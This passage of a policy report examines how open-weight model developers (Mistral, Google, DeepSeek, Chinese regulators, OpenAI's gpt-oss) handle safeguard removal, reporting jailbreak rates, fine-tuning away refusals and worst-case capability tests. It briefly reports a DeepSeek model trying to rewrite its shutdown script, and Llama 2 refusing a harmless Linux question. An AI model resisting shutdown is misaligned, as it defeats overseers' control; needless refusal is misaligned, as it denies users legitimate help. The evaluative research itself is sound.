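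The advice and tools depend on the deployer's cooperation. Someone who wants to spread disinformation can leave the watermark off. The fine-tuning guides teach the same technique that an attacker uses to remove refusals, with different examples. That isn't a reason to withhold the guides, since fine-tuning is common knowledge and honest developers need it to make their products safer.

On its product page, *Gemma 4*, Google DeepMind tells businesses that the model goes through the same "infrastructure security protocols" as its proprietary models. That may reassure a company worried about where its model came from, but it doesn't cover what people do to the weights after downloading them.

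### Mistral's optional guardrails

Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023. It wrote in the announcement that the chat version "does not have any moderation mechanism". It described this version as a quick demonstration that the underlying model was easy to fine-tune, and invited the community to help make the model respect guardrails for products that need moderated output.

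The paper that followed, *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023), described two guardrails that deployers could add. The first was a short instruction, placed before the conversation, that told the model to avoid harmful content. With it, the model declined all 175 unsafe prompts in Mistral's test. The second was to have the model classify prompts or answers as acceptable or harmful. The deployer could then choose which categories to block.

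Mistral argued for this approach on the grounds that products need different kinds of moderation. A forum and a company tracking mentions of its brand don't have to block the same things. Mistral also wanted to avoid needless refusals. When it asked its own model and Llama 2's chat model how to kill a Linux process (stop a program), its own answered correctly even with the safety instruction in place, while Llama 2's refused.

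Anyone who runs the model can remove this kind of guardrail by deleting the instruction, without fine-tuning. For a skilled attacker, the difference from Llama 2 was small, because refusal training takes only modest effort to undo. The difference mattered more for careless deployers and people without technical skill, who got a model with no protection unless they added it.

In the first *Gemma* report, Google compared its models with others, including Mistral's 7B chat model, and wrote that its own outperformed competitors on six standard safety benchmarks. Those benchmarks mostly measure toxicity, bias and truthfulness in the model as released, so they do not show which company's model would be more dangerous after an attacker altered it.

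In November 2024 Mistral launched a moderation service for developers, based on the one in its own chat application. The company described system-level guardrails as critical for protecting products, and by then its advice was close to Google's and Meta's. Deployers still decided whether to use the service and how strict to make it.

Mistral also promised more formal rules in May 2024, when it joined other developers at a summit in Seoul in committing to publish a safety framework for severe risks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a December 2025 survey by the evaluation organisation METR, covers twelve companies that had published such policies, including Google but not Mistral. The survey came out before Mistral Large 4's weights were released in October 2026, so it doesn't show which rules Mistral applied to that model. Mistral's statements about a 7-billion-parameter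 model from 2023 don't show this either.

### Where the two companies differ

Google's admission in 2024 went further than Mistral's in 2023. Mistral warned developers that its chat model came without moderation, which a deployer can add. Google warned that people could put a safety-trained model to malicious use and that it had no way to stop them. A deployer cannot stop them either, because the attacker has a separate copy of the model.

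Google and Mistral also published different kinds of tests. Mistral used 175 prompts to test whether an optional instruction made the model refuse. Google tested Gemma 2 for hacking, persuasion and other abilities that an attacker might want. Those results are more useful for deciding whether to release the weights at all. Google published much less of this kind of testing for Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, even as the models improved.

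Google and Mistral both expect the deployer to make the finished product safe. A business that added no safeguards of its own got some refusals from Gemma but could not count on any from Mistral 7B. If someone is determined to misuse the weights, this difference matters less than what the model can do once the refusals are gone, which neither company's early documents measured.

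## Chinese developers: what their papers, model cards and industry frameworks say

In September 2025 DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer of open-weight models, warned in a *Nature* article on its R1 model that people could fine-tune away the model's protections. The warning was about as plain as Google's in 2024. Like Meta and Google, DeepSeek advised companies that host the model to run filters around it. It also published test scores with and without its own filters, which show how much R1 depends on them. In December 2026 DeepSeek announced that it would require separate approval before publishing a model's weights.

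Many Chinese companies first built on Meta's open-weight Llama models, according to *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford HAI brief on Chinese open-weight developers. Webster notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot (maker of Kimi) and Zhipu (also called Z.AI, maker of GLM) now offer cheaper alternatives to closed American models. Alibaba's Qwen models are the other large family.

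### DeepSeek's warning about R1

In January 2025, DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a 671-billion-parameter model that reasons at length before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, says that a public model is "vulnerable to further fine-tuning that could compromise inherent safety protections". It also warns about jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests. It says that a jailbroken R1 might explain how to manufacture explosives, and that its stronger reasoning would make the plan more workable.

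Outside researchers had already shown that the first warning was justified. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, February 2025) called R1's guardrails "illusory and easily removed". It said the same of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, closed models that customers could fine-tune on the companies' servers. Those companies can still intervene on their servers, but DeepSeek cannot do so with downloaded copies of R1.

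The longer version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), describes the protections in the weights. The researchers gathered 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe and trained a scoring model on them. They then rewarded R1 when the scoring model rated its whole response safe, including the visible reasoning and the final answer. They used this kind of reward only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because R1 might have learned to exploit flaws in the scoring if they had used it for longer.

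### What the risk-control system does

DeepSeek's other protection runs on its own servers. After each exchange, the system checks the user's message against a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the question and R1's answer to another model, DeepSeek-V3, with a prompt that sets out eleven safety standards. V3 lists any standards the answer breaks, and the service can then retract the exchange. The standards cover weapons, drugs, hacking, local laws and policies, insults, investment advice and false promises about what the assistant can do. If a harmful question contains none of the keywords, V3 never reviews the answer.

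The downloadable R1 weights do not include this system. DeepSeek recommends that developers who offer R1 as a service build a similar one, and suggests adapting the standards to their own needs. The paper includes the full review prompt, which they can use as a starting point.

To measure the difference, the researchers wrote 20 questions for each of 28 kinds of harm and asked the models each one in Chinese and English, for a total of 1,120 questions. GPT-4o marked each response as safe, unsafe or a rejection. A safe response had to engage with the question and point out the risks, so a bare refusal didn't qualify. The researchers then repeated the test with jailbreaks drawn from a collection of 2,232 templates. The table gives the results that *DeepSeek-R1* reports for DeepSeek's two models.

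| Model | Unsafe, plain questions | Unsafe, with jailbreaks | Rejected, plain questions | Rejected, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% | 5.6% | 1.9% |
| R1 with risk control | 8.5% | 4.3% | 27.3% | 87.3% |
| V3 alone | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.1% | 8.9% |
| V3 with risk control | 5.3% | 2.3% | 25.4% | 46.5% |

Risk control greatly reduces unsafe responses, mostly by rejecting more prompts. With jailbreaks, R1's unsafe responses fell from 85.9% to 4.3%, but the service rejected 87.3% of the prompts. That is reasonable when someone is plainly trying to trick the model. Rejections of plain questions rose from 5.6% to 27.3%, which is a bigger drawback because some of those users would have been better served by a careful answer.

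DeepSeek's researchers write that open models face worse jailbreak problems because locally run copies lack a risk-control system. That explains only part of R1's 85.9% unsafe rate under jailbreaks. Jailbreaks raised V3's unsafe rate to only 36.4%, although it also ran without risk control and started from the same base model. Something in how DeepSeek trained R1 therefore made it much easier to jailbreak than V3.

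The researchers also conclude that R1 does exceptionally well on questions about illegal and criminal behaviour. This is true of the hosted service, where 6.6% of those responses were unsafe, but it would mislead someone who planned to run the weights without filters. Without risk control, 28.9% were unsafe, which is worse than R1's rates for discrimination (19.7%) and ethical issues (16.9%).

On six public safety tests, R1 averaged 95.0% with risk control and 85.9% without it. The entire difference comes from HarmBench, the only one of the six for which the researchers report separate scores. R1's score there fell from 89.3% to 35.0%. They attribute much of the low score to copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics, so it doesn't show that R1 readily helps with weapons. When they hid R1's reasoning and judged only the final answer, the score without risk control rose to 58.0%.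 Someone running the weights sees all of the reasoning, which a hosted service can hide.

R1 without risk control did better on a multilingual test. The researchers translated their questions into 50 languages and gave five points for a safe response, four for a rejection and none for an unsafe response. R1 earned 74.2% of the possible points without risk control and 85.9% with it, compared with 75.2% for GPT-4o. Even without risk control, R1 scored at least 60% in every language.

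### Versions that DeepSeek did not score

DeepSeek's safety report names fine-tuning as a danger but includes no test of a fine-tuned R1. The tests measure how often R1 gives an unsafe response, but not how much its knowledge of biology or hacking would help an attacker. They therefore provide only the compliance half of the calculation that Dombrowski and colleagues use, and only before refusal training is removed.

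DeepSeek also published R1-Zero, an earlier version. The company trained it from the base model by rewarding it for correct answers in mathematics, programming and logic and for putting its reasoning in the right format. Nothing in that training rewarded it for refusing harmful requests, so there are no trained refusals to remove. R1-Zero is harder to use than R1 because it sometimes mixes languages and its answers are difficult to read, but a skilled person could fix that with fine-tuning. The safety report has no scores for R1-Zero.

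The report also gives no scores for the six smaller models that DeepSeek released with R1. DeepSeek made them by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 examples, many of them produced with R1. One started as Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already given safety training, so DeepSeek was the downstream developer altering another company's model. Even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, so DeepSeek had good reason to test the altered model again. People are also more likely to run the smaller models at home, because the full R1 needs far more hardware.

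### Separate approval for weights

On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on severe risks. Clearing a model for DeepSeek's website or API does not automatically clear it for open-weight release, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The company considers four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It grades each area separately because a model with unremarkable overall scores may still be the strongest at hacking.

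| Level | How the model compares with existing ones | What DeepSeek requires before releasing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | Equal to or better than the strongest open-weight model, but below leading closed models | Analysis against red lines, measures to reduce risk, tests without guardrails, consideration of a phased release, and approval by an ethics committee |
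| L3 | Equal to or better than leading closed models | Documented evidence that the model is safely below the red lines, and the committee's approval |

The ethics committee has at least seven members, and DeepSeek says it will keep the teams that test models independent of those that release them.

TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek will not publish an L3 model's weights without evidence of a sufficient safety margin. As the press describes it, this rule is stricter than Google's, which lets the company weigh the benefits of open release against the risks. But DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits to determine the margin, and ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek has not committed to publishing the full analysis, so outsiders may be unable to check the decision.

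At the lowest level, DeepSeek relies on much the same argument as Google's "negligible effect", and the point of comparison changes with each release. If DeepSeek rates a model L2 for hacking and another company then publishes a stronger open-weight one, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 even though it hasn't changed, and DeepSeek can release it under standard procedures. The red lines limit this only for models that DeepSeek places at L2 or L3.

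The tests without guardrails are a clear improvement on the R1 report. DeepSeek will switch off its server-side filters and assess the model in all four areas. Switching off the filters leaves the model's own refusals in place, and neither ChinaTechNews nor TechNode mentions fine-tuning the model as an attacker would. If the testers only remove the filters, a model that refuses a dangerous task could appear unable to do it.

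Missing filters can matter even when nobody intends harm, because a business that downloads the weights and adds no safeguards runs the model without the provider's guardrails. About a week before DeepSeek published the policy, Concordia AI reported tests in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40% of trials without those guardrails and 12% with filters on.

### Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu

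Zhipu set out its own position in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which it wrote with Concordia AI. The framework explains what a developer cannot control after release more fully than DeepSeek's single sentence in *Nature*. This lack of control becomes more serious as Zhipu's GLM models improve. Shen reported in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (2026) that by July 2026 GLM-5.2 was closing the gap with the best closed models quickly enough for analysts to expect new Chinese rules.

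Alibaba contributed to a government-guided 2025 framework that discusses the criminal use of open models. The company also offers deployers a filter model, Qwen3Guard. In DeepSeek's comparison, Qwen2.5 72B gave unsafe responses to 13.8% of plain questions and 29.7% of questions with jailbreaks, both lower than R1's rates without risk control. DeepSeek's figures for other companies' models may include external filters, so they may not measure the protections in Qwen's weights alone. Dombrowski and colleagues showed that Qwen's refusals are easy to remove, as did Hossain and colleagues.

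The successful removal of refusals from Moonshot's Kimi K2 suggests that size alone does not protect them. Judging by Meta's chemistry and biology tests, an attacker with enough computing power would have more to gain from altering the newer Kimi K3 than Glimmer or Gemma.

### State guidance, research proposals and company promises

The Chinese government supports open models and also wants control over AI. In July 2026 Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that "we must … encourage open source". Webster points out that Xi went on to call for security and controllability, a pairing Chinese leaders have used since 2014. Some observers concluded from the speech that China would keep releasing weights whatever the risks, but Webster argues that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness and control.

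The most relevant state document is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025. It is non-binding guidance from TC260, which writes technical standards, and the national computer emergency centre. Both are under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls the framework the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open-weight models. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* says the framework was updated partly because small open-source models had made it easier to get started with AI.

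The framework says that a flaw in an open base model can spread to every product built on it, and that open models will make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". The second danger is safeguard removal or something very close to it. The only proposed remedy is to strengthen assessment of how flaws spread from open and foundation models, which does little about criminals who alter a model on purpose. Sheehan and Singer find this remedy unsatisfying, though they consider the acknowledgement of the dangers significant.

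To reduce the danger from weapons of mass destruction, the framework also recommends excluding sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles from training. This may be more effective because, unlike a filter on a server, it would affect every downloaded copy. The recommendation is voluntary, like the rest of the framework, but TC260 tends to turn guidance into standards quickly. Ten days after publishing the framework, it invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks.

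Research institutes have also made proposals. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI publish the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, whose version 2.0 includes red lines for the most severe risks. The framework has no legal force, but DeepSeek refers to its red-line categories in the December policy. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Open-Source AI* (2025), a Chinese-language report, proposes an initiative for "responsible open-source AI" and cautions against assuming that the benefits of openness will come automatically. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance from a state research academy, calls for a systematic framework that companies can follow, because traditional management methods fit AI poorly.

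Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, agreed to voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, around the time that DeepSeek and Moonshot were releasing reasoning models to compete with OpenAI's o1. Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote in a commentary the following month that concern about risk was growing along with these capabilities. DeepSeek says in a guide to how its models work that it takes an open-source approach and wants to reduce the risks of improper use. DeepSeek's December policy is much more specific than the commitments or the guide, but it is also a company rule that DeepSeek can rewrite.

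### Why China's binding rules stop at the download

China's main binding rules on generative AI, the interim measures of 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They cover both open and closed models, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in *Beyond the Binary* (2025), a report for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. The measures mostly concern content, intellectual property and users' rights, and focus less on the unexpected abilities of advanced models. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a recommended national standard (GB/T) that took effect that November, adds basic safety requirements for the same kind of service.

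Services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people also have to register with the authorities. An article on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, calls this category vague and reports that about 2,353 firms had registered 3,739 tools by April 2025. It also mentions exemptions for open-source AI and a warning that these could create risks if regulators handle them carelessly.

Each of these duties depends on a provider that a Chinese regulator can reach. If a company in Brazil downloads Qwen and runs it on its own machines for Brazilian customers, it isn't serving the public in China, and Alibaba isn't running the service. The regulator cannot order the Brazilian company to filter answers. Alibaba cannot filter them either, because filters on its own servers don't affect the copy in Brazil. In the *Scientific American* article *China's open AI models are testing America's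 approach to AI safety*, Hall treats the popularity of Chinese models as a sign of how little developer-controlled safeguards can do once the weights are public.

Chinese rules can still have an indirect effect abroad. To satisfy regulators at home, a developer that trains one model for both China and foreign markets may train it to refuse some requests or leave material out of its training data. Those choices shape the weights that foreign users download. Before relying on a model's good behaviour in a Chinese chat service, a business should find out which part of that behaviour comes from the weights.

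### Lower concern, or safety work in a different place

DeepSeek released R1 eight months before the *Nature* article appeared. One explanation, given in CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, is that DeepSeek cared less about safety than its American competitors did. The commentary accuses DeepSeek of sacrificing protections to the Communist Party's desire for speed and influence. Some of the company's own evidence fits with haste. It took most of its public benchmark results from an independent leaderboard in April 2025, three months after releasing weights it could not recall. R1's jailbreak results were also poor, even compared with those of DeepSeek's previous model.

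The motive is much harder to establish. DeepSeek measured R1 with and without risk control, published the unflattering figures itself, and had built a risk-control system that worked well against jailbreaks. This fits the other explanation, that the company did much of its safety work on the hosted service because Chinese law places the duties there and it could fix mistakes there. Publishing in a journal also gave DeepSeek a reason to describe the work. Fang Liang, quoted by tech360.tv, expects peer review to make other Chinese companies more open about safety, as long as they want to publish in leading journals.

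In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found gaps at American and European companies too. Meta had released Llama 4 without a public assessment against its own safety framework, and Mistral had published a scheme for moderating inputs but no further tests of dangerous capabilities. They found uneven practice across the industry and no common standard for deciding when to release weights.

The web edition of the Centre for Future Generations' report *Beyond the binary* contrasts DeepSeek with Anthropic. Anthropic flagged its closed model Opus 4 as a potentially high risk for weapons of mass destruction. Around the same time, DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher than Opus 4 on combined capability benchmarks. *Beyond the binary* concedes that those benchmarks don't match Anthropic's undisclosed risk tests, so R1 may have been less useful to a weapons maker despite its better average.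 Nobody outside DeepSeek could tell whether it was, because the company's safety report did not measure how much R1 could help someone build such weapons.

R1 is therefore better explained by DeepSeek doing its safety work elsewhere than by indifference to safety. But someone who downloaded R1 still got a model that answered 86% of jailbreak prompts unsafely, however good the filters on DeepSeek's website were. The problem is not obviously fixed in newer DeepSeek weights, judging by UK AISI's tests of V4-Pro.

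Under its December 2026 policy, DeepSeek no longer treats a safe service as sufficient grounds for releasing a model. Future model cards must state which risks DeepSeek evaluated and why it published the weights. If DeepSeek's testers also fine-tune away a model's refusals and the company reports what the model can then do, it will have measured the danger it described in *Nature*.

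## OpenAI's gpt-oss: assume removal and test the worst version

On August 5, 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. It assumed that attackers would remove the models' safeguards, so before the release it trained a dangerous version of the larger model, a method it calls malicious fine-tuning. It then tested how much that version could help with biological threats and hacking. OpenAI concluded that the altered model stayed below the company's "High" danger level and added little to what other open models could already do.

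### What OpenAI admits

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get past their refusals or "directly optimize for harm". They could do so "without the possibility for OpenAI to implement additional mitigations or to revoke access".

OpenAI warns that an attacker can get the model to comply with harmful requests, and can also make it better at fulfilling them, for instance by training it on specialist material. OpenAI tested for both.

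OpenAI publishes "system cards" for its hosted products, but it called the gpt-oss document a "model card" because many other people will build the systems in which the models run and make their own decisions about safety. It tells businesses that they may need extra safeguards to match the protections on its own services, which is close to Meta's advice to deployers.

In one test, a user tried to make the model say a phrase that the operator's instructions had forbidden. The larger gpt-oss model followed the operator's instructions 78% of the time, compared with 92% for o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar ability. A business that relies on written instructions to control gpt-oss therefore gets weaker protection than OpenAI gets from the same method.

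OpenAI also did not apply safety training to the model's visible reasoning, because penalising a model for unwanted reasoning may teach it to hide that reasoning. As a result, the reasoning can contain material that breaks OpenAI's policies, and the company tells developers to filter or summarise it before showing it to users.

The released model resisted ordinary jailbreaks about as well as o4-mini, avoiding unsafe answers at least 97.9% of the time in each of four sets of harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's paper on the dangerous version, that such tests have a key flaw when the weights are public, because they cover only the version that the developer released. They give the reports on Gemma and Llama 3 as examples.

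OpenAI had already argued for a broader test in a comment to the NTIA, the US agency that advises on telecommunications policy. In the card, OpenAI repeats that testing should include "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model". In July 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said more safety tests were needed before the release, according to Heise's *OpenAI publishes new open models*.

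### How malicious fine-tuning works

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three dangers: biological and chemical threats, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development. Wallace and colleagues altered gpt-oss for biology and for hacking. They left out the third danger because the model was far from the framework's High level in that category and they thought further training was unlikely to change that.

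The researchers then chose to imitate an attacker who is technically skilled, can collect specialist data and can spend at least a million dollars on computing, but could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods, which few real attackers could match.

OpenAI first trained gpt-oss further to remove its refusals. The resulting model refused almost no unsafe prompts and scored as well as before on a general science test. This confirmed that the safeguards in gpt-oss can be removed, like those in the Llama and Qwen models that Dombrowski and colleagues altered.

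Next, the researchers tried to make the model more capable. For biology, they trained it to search the web while it worked and gave it additional expert material. For hacking, they trained it in a coding environment on "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a system to find hidden text. They blocked websites that contained the solutions and kept the hardest challenges for the final test.

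OpenAI compared the result with its closed model o3, which served as a reference point for the High level because the company had already judged it to be below that level. It also compared the result with three Chinese open-weight models that attackers could already download: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

Finally, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and concluded that the altered gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either area. Wallace and colleagues describe OpenAI's decision as a "holistic process" that considers not only test scores but also how an attack might happen and which safeguards are available.

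The test covered a nearly finished version of the larger model, and OpenAI kept the altered weights private. The researchers did not test gpt-oss-20b in the same way. That model is weaker and would probably have produced a weaker result, but many more people could alter and use it because it runs on a machine with as little as 16 GB of memory.

### What the altered model could do in biology

OpenAI used four main biology tests. One has multiple-choice questions about practical know-how that is hard to find in print. Another requires written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. In ProtocolQA, the model has to find mistakes in published laboratory procedures. In TroubleshootingBench, it has to find mistakes in procedures that scientists wrote from their own experience and that are not available online.

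The table gives the scores from Wallace and colleagues, in percent, with OpenAI's expert baselines for comparison.

| Model | Practical know-how | Threat questions | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b as released | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| Refusals removed | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| Refusals removed, with browsing | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| Refusals removed, with browsing and biology training | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
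| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| OpenAI o3, refusals removed, with browsing | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| Expert baseline | 63 | about 20 | 54 | 36.4 |

The threat questions show most clearly why OpenAI altered the model before testing it. The released version scored zero on them because it refused to answer. With its refusals removed, the model scored 62.5%, and with browsing and biology training it scored 71.5%, far above the expert baseline.

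Removing refusals made little difference to the other three scores, because those questions are harmless and the released model already answered them. Browsing added about eight points on practical know-how. The extra biology training added only a few points on any test, although the researchers had aimed part of it at finding errors in laboratory procedures, where early versions were furthest behind the experts.

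The altered model was about level with o3 on the first two tests and clearly behind it on the two about laboratory mistakes. Wallace and colleagues write that it scored one point higher than o3 on practical know-how, but their chart shows o3 ahead by 1.2 points, which agrees with the model card. Either difference is too small to matter much.

The comparison with other open models is more mixed. DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models scored higher than the altered gpt-oss on the threat questions, though within the margin of error, and Kimi K2 came within about a point of it on practical know-how. On TroubleshootingBench, the altered model beat the best of the other open models by more than seven points, and the released version beat it by almost five. Wallace and colleagues call both leads statistically significant. This result is the weakest point in OpenAI's case that the model added little, because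 the models lacked hands-on laboratory skill most of all.

The comparison also favours gpt-oss. The researchers used jailbreaks to get past the Chinese models' refusals but did not fine-tune those models or let them browse. When gpt-oss had only its refusals removed, it beat all three models only on TroubleshootingBench. An attacker who put the same effort into Kimi K2 or Qwen3 might have closed some of the gap, so the study underestimates how dangerous those models could become.

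SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies risks from biotechnology, ran further tests for OpenAI. On average across four question sets, the altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than a version of DeepSeek's model with browsing. SecureBio also probed the model by hand and gave it longer design tasks. OpenAI reports in the card that the altered model was less reliable than o3 on this work and went into less depth.

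### What it could do in hacking

Malicious fine-tuning hardly improved the model at hacking. On the professional-level challenges, the altered model scored slightly higher than the released one, but the difference was within the margin of error. The altered model scored three percentage points below o3. A challenge counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts.

Wallace and colleagues also tested models on five simulated networks, where the model had to plan an attack and carry it out in several steps. No model succeeded on any of them unaided. Wallace and colleagues imply in the paper that models had some success when given a rough plan, but OpenAI writes in the card that no model solved any scenario even with hints.

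Removing refusals and allowing browsing, the two changes that helped most in biology, helped little in the hacking tests. The released gpt-oss never refused a request in these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. The model did not try browsing in 74% of attempts, and browsing produced useful information in only 4%.

Most of the model's failures came from misjudging time limits, making mistakes with its tools, or giving up on promising approaches too soon, and had little to do with its knowledge of security. The researchers tried several other ways to improve its performance, such as training it on a stronger model's successful attempts, but none added more than four percentage points.

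Repeated attempts might help an attacker more. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. That many attempts would probably expose someone breaking into a live network, but they would be less of an obstacle to someone searching a copy of public software for flaws, because nobody would be watching.

These results are reassuring about gpt-oss, but they may not hold for later models. If general clumsiness was the model's main limitation, a model that is better at long tasks in general should also be better at hacking, even if its developer never trains it to hack.

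### What outside reviewers could see

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method before the release. METR has published its own account of the review.

METR saw an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts from tests of an altered version of o4-mini, on which OpenAI had first tried the method. The reviewers also questioned the researchers in a meeting that lasted one hour, according to OpenAI's model card. OpenAI then took their comments into account when it ran the experiments on gpt-oss.

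OpenAI limited recommendations to those that concerned severe risks and could be carried out within 14 business days, with data that OpenAI could obtain. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release it. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that let OpenAI review and approve its account. At OpenAI's request, METR removed one passage, which compared the published paper with a confidential draft. METR says the removal did not change its conclusions.

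METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline. A model that did well on ProtocolQA might therefore qualify as High, so it was important to get that test right.

OpenAI found that an earlier version of ProtocolQA had overstated the models' performance. It corrected the test and ran every model again. It also took up METR's advice to:

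- train the altered model on tasks more like those in ProtocolQA;
- show how scores changed with more attempts;
- describe the imagined attacker's resources;
- report results with only the refusals removed, so that readers could tell a refusal from a lack of ability.

In response to the reviewers, OpenAI added TroubleshootingBench as well, because its questions could not have leaked into anyone's training data.

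All the reviewers together made 22 recommendations. According to OpenAI, it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that they had marked as urgent. It explains in the card why it turned down the other three:

| Urgent recommendation | OpenAI's reason for declining |
|---|---|
| Let the model make several attempts and pick the best, in every test | It had tried this in some tests and expected little further gain |
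| Stop using ProtocolQA to decide whether a model is High | The test is imperfect but measures something the others miss |
| Measure how far an open model could fill in answers that a closed model refuses | Closed models rarely refuse the harmless questions in most of its tests, so the result would reveal little |

The first two reasons are sensible, and the results support the first. The third is less satisfying, because a real attacker could use the best closed model for most of a project and an altered open model only for the parts that the closed one refuses. Even a weaker open model could be valuable to that attacker. OpenAI is right that its tests were poorly suited to measuring this danger, which remains unmeasured.

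METR mainly criticized OpenAI for not publishing clear criteria for the High level, such as which expert baselines a model would have to beat. When METR raised this again after the paper came out, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, meaning it had written them down before the tests, but it did not disclose them or explain how it had chosen them. METR counts five of its six urgent recommendations as carried out and the sixth, on these criteria, as partly addressed.

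METR writes that OpenAI reported adopting nine of its 17 recommendations, but the figures in METR's own summary add up to eight. The disagreement over thresholds matters far more, because without the thresholds nobody outside OpenAI can check how close the altered model came to High.

### Does the altered model stay below "High"?

OpenAI gave two reasons for considering the release acceptable. The first is that even a skilled attacker could not raise gpt-oss-120b to the High level. In biology, a model at that level could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what the novice could get elsewhere. This claim concerns the model's own abilities, so it does not depend on what other companies have released.

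The claim is true only if Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI came close to the worst version an attacker could make. Their skills and equipment are good reasons to think they did. But they acknowledge that they had fairly little training data, with no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws. They also used simple tools, and more elaborate ones have improved hacking performance in other studies. Finally, they did not restore the documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's original training data.

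The tests are also only an indirect measure of what people could do in practice. Most of the biology questions are harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. A high score doesn't prove that a novice could create a threat with the model's help, nor does a low score on two laboratory tests rule it out. OpenAI ran no trial in which novices worked with the altered model.

The argument also depends on the High threshold being set correctly. The altered model beat the expert baseline on practical know-how and on the threat questions, as o3 had, but fell short of it on the two tests about laboratory mistakes. The conclusion that the model was below High therefore seems to rest heavily on those two tests. OpenAI was also already building models near that threshold. In July 2025, a few weeks before it released gpt-oss, it had treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as High in biology.

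Even if OpenAI's claim was right in August 2025, it could become false later, because attackers can give the same model better tools or fine-tune it with better data and new methods. If one of these raised gpt-oss to High, OpenAI could not withdraw it. METR also notes that the test did not cover actors with more resources than OpenAI's imagined attacker, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for honest purposes and publishes the result, which others could then misuse.

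### Does it add little to existing open models?

OpenAI's second reason is that releasing gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Google made a similar argument for the early Gemma models, as Meta did for Glimmer. OpenAI's argument is stronger because the company tested a version of gpt-oss that it had deliberately made more dangerous, rather than the released version, against rival models.

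This claim depends on the rivals being models an attacker could realistically use instead. As with Glimmer and Gemma, scores alone can't establish that, because a rival may be much harder to run. The larger gpt-oss model needs a single data-centre graphics card with 80 GB of memory, far less hardware than Kimi K2. Wallace and colleagues list ease of running and fine-tuning among the factors they did not consider.

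The claim also depends on timing. When OpenAI began its comparison, DeepSeek's R1-0528 was the main open rival, but Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out partway through. On practical know-how, the altered gpt-oss led R1-0528 by 7.0 points but Kimi K2 by only 1.1. Another company's release had removed most of OpenAI's apparent contribution on that test within weeks, although gpt-oss had become no safer.

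That is a fair reason for OpenAI to worry less about its own release, since people would still have had Kimi K2 if gpt-oss had stayed closed. But, as with Meta's comparison for Glimmer, many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk.

### What happens as models improve

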